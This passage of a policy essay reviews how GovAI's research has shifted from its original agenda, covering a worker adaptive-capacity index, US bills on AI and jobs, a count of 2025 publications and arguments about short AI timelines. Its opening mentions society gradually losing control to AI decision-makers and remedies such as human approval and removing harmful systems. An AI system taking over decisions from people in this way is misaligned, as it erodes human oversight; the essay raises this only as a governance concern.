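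The paper also addresses the agenda's broadest concerns through the example of society gradually losing control to AI decision-makers, for which it cites Dafoe on value erosion. It suggests requiring human approval for some decisions and letting governments remove harmful AI systems from critical roles. Like any remedy for value erosion, these rules would also have to bind a firm's competitors.

### Measuring who could cope with losing a job

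Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a whole society's ability to run this cycle. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, measure the ability of workers to cope with one particular shock. Their index covers 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of the US workforce, and combines four characteristics:

- savings that people can spend quickly, minus unsecured debts such as credit card balances
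- how similar the occupation's skills are to those that other jobs require
- how many jobs there are per square mile where these workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

For the second characteristic, they compare the occupation with every other occupation. If another occupation employs *E* people, has a skill similarity of *s* and is expected to grow at rate *g*, the occupation's transferability is

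*T* = Σ *E* *s* (1 + *g*) / Σ *E* (1 + *g*).

For example, suppose there are only two other occupations, with a million jobs each. One has a similarity of 0.8 and is expected to grow by 10%, while the other has a similarity of 0.4 and is expected to shrink by 10%. The measure is then (0.88 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.62. Without the growth forecasts it would be 0.60, so forecasts of ordinary size change it only slightly.

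Manning and Aguirre then measure each characteristic in standard deviations from the average and give all four equal weight. An occupation with scores of −0.5 for savings, 0.2 for skills, −0.6 for location and −0.7 for age averages −0.4. They convert these averages into percentiles. Secretaries and administrative assistants score 14, meaning their occupation ranks above those of only 14% of workers. Marketing managers, who are about equally exposed to AI, score 100.

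Workers with greater exposure tend to have greater capacity to adapt, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million have above-median capacity, and 6.1 million are in the lowest quarter for capacity. These 6.1 million are mostly clerical and administrative staff and make up 4.2% of the workforce. Their share of local employment is largest in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, but it is between 3.1% and 5.2% in nine out of ten urban areas. If the group included all highly exposed workers with below-median capacity, it would number 10.6 million.

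The index is a better guide than exposure alone to who would need help, but much of the encouraging overall result comes from savings, which have by far the strongest link with exposure. Savings let people keep paying their bills while they look for work. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that evidence that savings lead to better-paid jobs is limited.

In *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, a comment on an earlier draft, Papanikolaou (2025) pointed out that new technology can hurt experienced workers even in growing occupations, because employers may hire newcomers with different skills. In data from 1980 to 2010, technologies that made workers more productive reduced the earnings of many people already in the affected jobs, especially older workers and those who earned more than their colleagues. A well-paid specialist in a growing occupation may therefore be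 less secure than the index suggests. He also recommended testing a version of the index that includes housing wealth, and basing its weights on evidence of how workers recover.

The index is also of little use for assessing young people looking for work in exposed occupations, the group with the clearest signs of trouble so far. It scores people by occupation, so it gives a graduate who never gets a first job in software the same score as an average software developer, even though she doesn't have that developer's savings.

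The index's largest limitation is that it assumes displaced workers can move to other occupations. If AI made the same skills worthless in hundreds of occupations at once, moving between them would not help. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge this, and add that the historical evidence behind the index may not hold if AI reshapes the whole economy. The index suits a transition in which some jobs disappear and others remain, which is only one of the futures the agenda considered.

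### Six bills about data and training

American legislators have mostly prepared for the same kind of transition. In June 2026, GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* examined six bills on AI and work that members of Congress had introduced in the year to 15 March 2026. The bills' two priorities were collecting better data and supporting training.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require certain employers to report every quarter how many layoffs, new hires, retrained workers and unfilled positions were "substantially" due to AI, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*. Reliable reporting would be hard, because a company that buys an AI system, loses a customer and then dismisses 50 people may not know what caused the layoffs.

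Existing figures have the same problem. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that US employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 a year earlier. That was 21% of all the cuts recorded by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. Employers may not have given their real reasons. The total is also small beside the roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in the United States in a typical month, but it leaves out people whom companies never hired.

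GovAI's brief also expresses doubt that training grants and pilots could grow quickly enough if AI's effects come faster than those of earlier technologies. It recommends better measurement, stronger unemployment insurance, and policies that governments can expand as the effects grow. It also goes well beyond the six bills by recommending that governments plan for scenarios in which AI drastically transforms the labor market.

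Some later proposals go further than data and training. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) quotes supporters of a bill that would use Kelly's proposed industry-financed fund for training and a stronger safety net. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a Senate bill from October that would cover more kinds of workers and let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with the current standard of up to 26 weeks.

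National unemployment has reached 8.5% in only four periods since 1948, most recently in 2020. The longer benefits would help in a sudden crisis but might never start during a slow decline in office hiring. Benefits of this kind don't change who owns the AI, but a system that reliably supports people for a year would give a government more time to decide what to do about ownership.

### What GovAI published in 2025

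GovAI's annual report for 2025 lists 28 publications, which roughly indicate how much of the agenda GovAI still covers. The table counts each publication once, under the part of the agenda that best fits its main question, regardless of length or the number of GovAI authors.

| Part of the agenda | Publications | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | 9 | Forecasts of biological risk, trends in AI supercomputers |
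| Forms of government (4.1) | 0 | |
| Jobs, inequality and redistribution (4.2) | 2 | Firms' exposure to AI, the trial with law students |
| Public opinion and regulation (4.3) | 2 | The review of public attitudes, a survey of local officials |
| International political economy (5) | 2 | Data center costs, international benefit sharing |
| International security (6) | 0 | |
| Ideal governance (7 to 9) | 0 | |
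| No close match: rules for current developers and AI agents | 13 | Outside checks on companies' safety promises, labels for AI agents |

Six of the 28 publications, or 21%, address the agenda's questions about domestic politics and the world economy. The list also includes eight other outputs, mostly short articles. Five of these are about jobs, trade or sharing wealth, so counting all eight would raise the share to 11 of 36, or 31%.

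Several classifications are debatable, though the count of zero for forms of government is harder to dispute. The benefit-sharing report could count as ideal governance, because it is about how the world should divide the gains from AI. The 13 publications on current rules could also go under institutions, since the agenda includes the question of what institutions AI needs. But most of them cover how to supervise existing companies or manage AI agents within existing legal systems, not what ideal institutions would look like.

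### Has GovAI narrowed?

GovAI's work in 2025 was clearly narrower than the agenda, though broader on economics than its own work in 2018. The clearest loss is in research on how governments and the wider world should be organized. GovAI's research team had grown to 17 people by the end of 2025, so a shortage of staff does not explain this loss.

The benefit-sharing report is good evidence against a complete shift to near-term policy, because it considers what people in countries without an AI industry should receive. The call to plan for drastic scenarios shows that GovAI still takes them seriously, but it is weaker evidence because recommending a plan takes much less work than writing one.

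GovAI's plans for 2026 include new work on resilience, the automation of AI research, economic growth, and the use of AI by states, including their armed forces. The work on states could return to the agenda's concerns about repression and coups if it covers what happens when rulers need fewer soldiers and officials. If it is mainly about how armies buy and test AI, it would fit better under international security. The work on resilience could be broader than the adaptive capacity index, since Bernardi and colleagues applied the idea to elections and political control. GovAI also expects to write more about companies' new legal duties and about threats such as attacks on electrical grids, so the new work may not change the overall balance much.

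### Why the work changed

Requests from officials and companies probably drew GovAI away from theories of states and firms, and they also explain much of the wider pattern. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Sam Manning wrote about how the Department of Labor could carry out its task of measuring AI's effects on jobs. Few officials ask for help designing a world institution. But GovAI also influences the requests it receives. It is opening an office in Washington, where it will presumably hear more about what US policymakers want to know.

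Available data affect how researchers study a question more than which questions they choose. Manning and Aguirre could combine detailed public statistics on skills, savings and employment, while nobody has comparable data on governments that have replaced their officials with AI. Data on AI-enabled biological attacks are also scarce, but GovAI studies them by asking experts and forecasters for estimates, and it could use the same method for political risks.

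GovAI's main funders in 2025 included Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. All three support work on catastrophic risks, so their interests fit the research on biological weapons better than the research on clerks. There is no public evidence that they chose GovAI's topics, and they had little obvious reason to discourage work on totalitarianism.

The dangers of current models are a stronger explanation. One GovAI report estimated that if AI helped many more science graduates make a virus and plan an attack, the annual probability of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. The estimate is very uncertain, but a separate forecasting study found that AI systems had already crossed capability thresholds that experts had not expected until after 2030. An institute that believes such findings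 has good reason to work on these dangers first.

Other groups have also taken over some of the agenda. Forethought studies coups and long-run political order, and SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) describes a task force on retraining workers for jobs that use AI. But specialization among groups doesn't explain the decline in GovAI's theoretical work, which came before Forethought took up much of it. It also doesn't explain GovAI's labor research, because far more economists were working on that subject outside GovAI. Demand from officials and Manning's experience with exposure measures explain the labor research better.

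### The argument from short timelines

Some people may think that GovAI is right to leave questions of political order alone because advanced AI is so close. Dafoe's remark in 2018 that domestic politics matters less on short timelines supports this view, and so does part of his 2020 essay. There he wrote that if a superintelligent agent could soon gain a decisive advantage, it would make more sense to concentrate on the leading labs and on safety. The argument needs three premises:

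1. AI will probably transform society within a few years.
2. Research on taxes, elections and constitutions cannot help in that time.
3. Work on dangerous models and near-term policy can.

Forecasts from 2026 give the first premise considerable support. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. By contrast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect institutions to slow the transition.

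Even the AI Futures Project's figures leave a large chance of a slower transition. Suppose a three-year study of how to tax AI profits would be useless if AI transformed society before it was finished, and fully useful otherwise. A 50% chance of the fast outcome would halve the study's expected value, but the study could still be worth the effort if almost nobody else were working on the question.

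The second premise is partly right, since countries rarely rewrite their constitutions in two years. But governments can act quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits within weeks of the pandemic reaching the United States. It chose a flat amount largely because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a supplement based on each person's wages, so many people received more than they had earned at work. Better preparation would have been valuable because there was so little time. An income plan for people who lose their jobs to AI, or a rule that keeps military AI under the control of several authorities, could be equally useful in a crisis if someone had already drafted it.

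Research can also begin with effects that are already visible. Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets* (2026) quotes the economist Jon Hartley's conclusion that AI has not yet caused substantial disruption across the labor market as a whole. But young people in exposed occupations have had more trouble getting hired. The Pentagon has also tried to force an AI company to drop its limits on military use. Researchers can therefore study who gains from AI and what a government can make a developer do without waiting for superintelligence. If AI transforms society soon, there will also be less time to correct the distribution of power that exists at that point.

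The third premise is convincing for biological risks, where a company can change a model's safeguards within weeks, but much less so for retraining. Testing a course properly takes years, and AI may have learned the job by the time the results come in. Short timelines therefore support GovAI's research on dangerous models, but they weaken the case for pilot retraining programs at least as much as the case for studying political order, so they cannot justify its current mix of work as a whole. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2028 should instead help a government prepare to pay millions of people who have lost their income, and work out in advance who would have to fund the payments.
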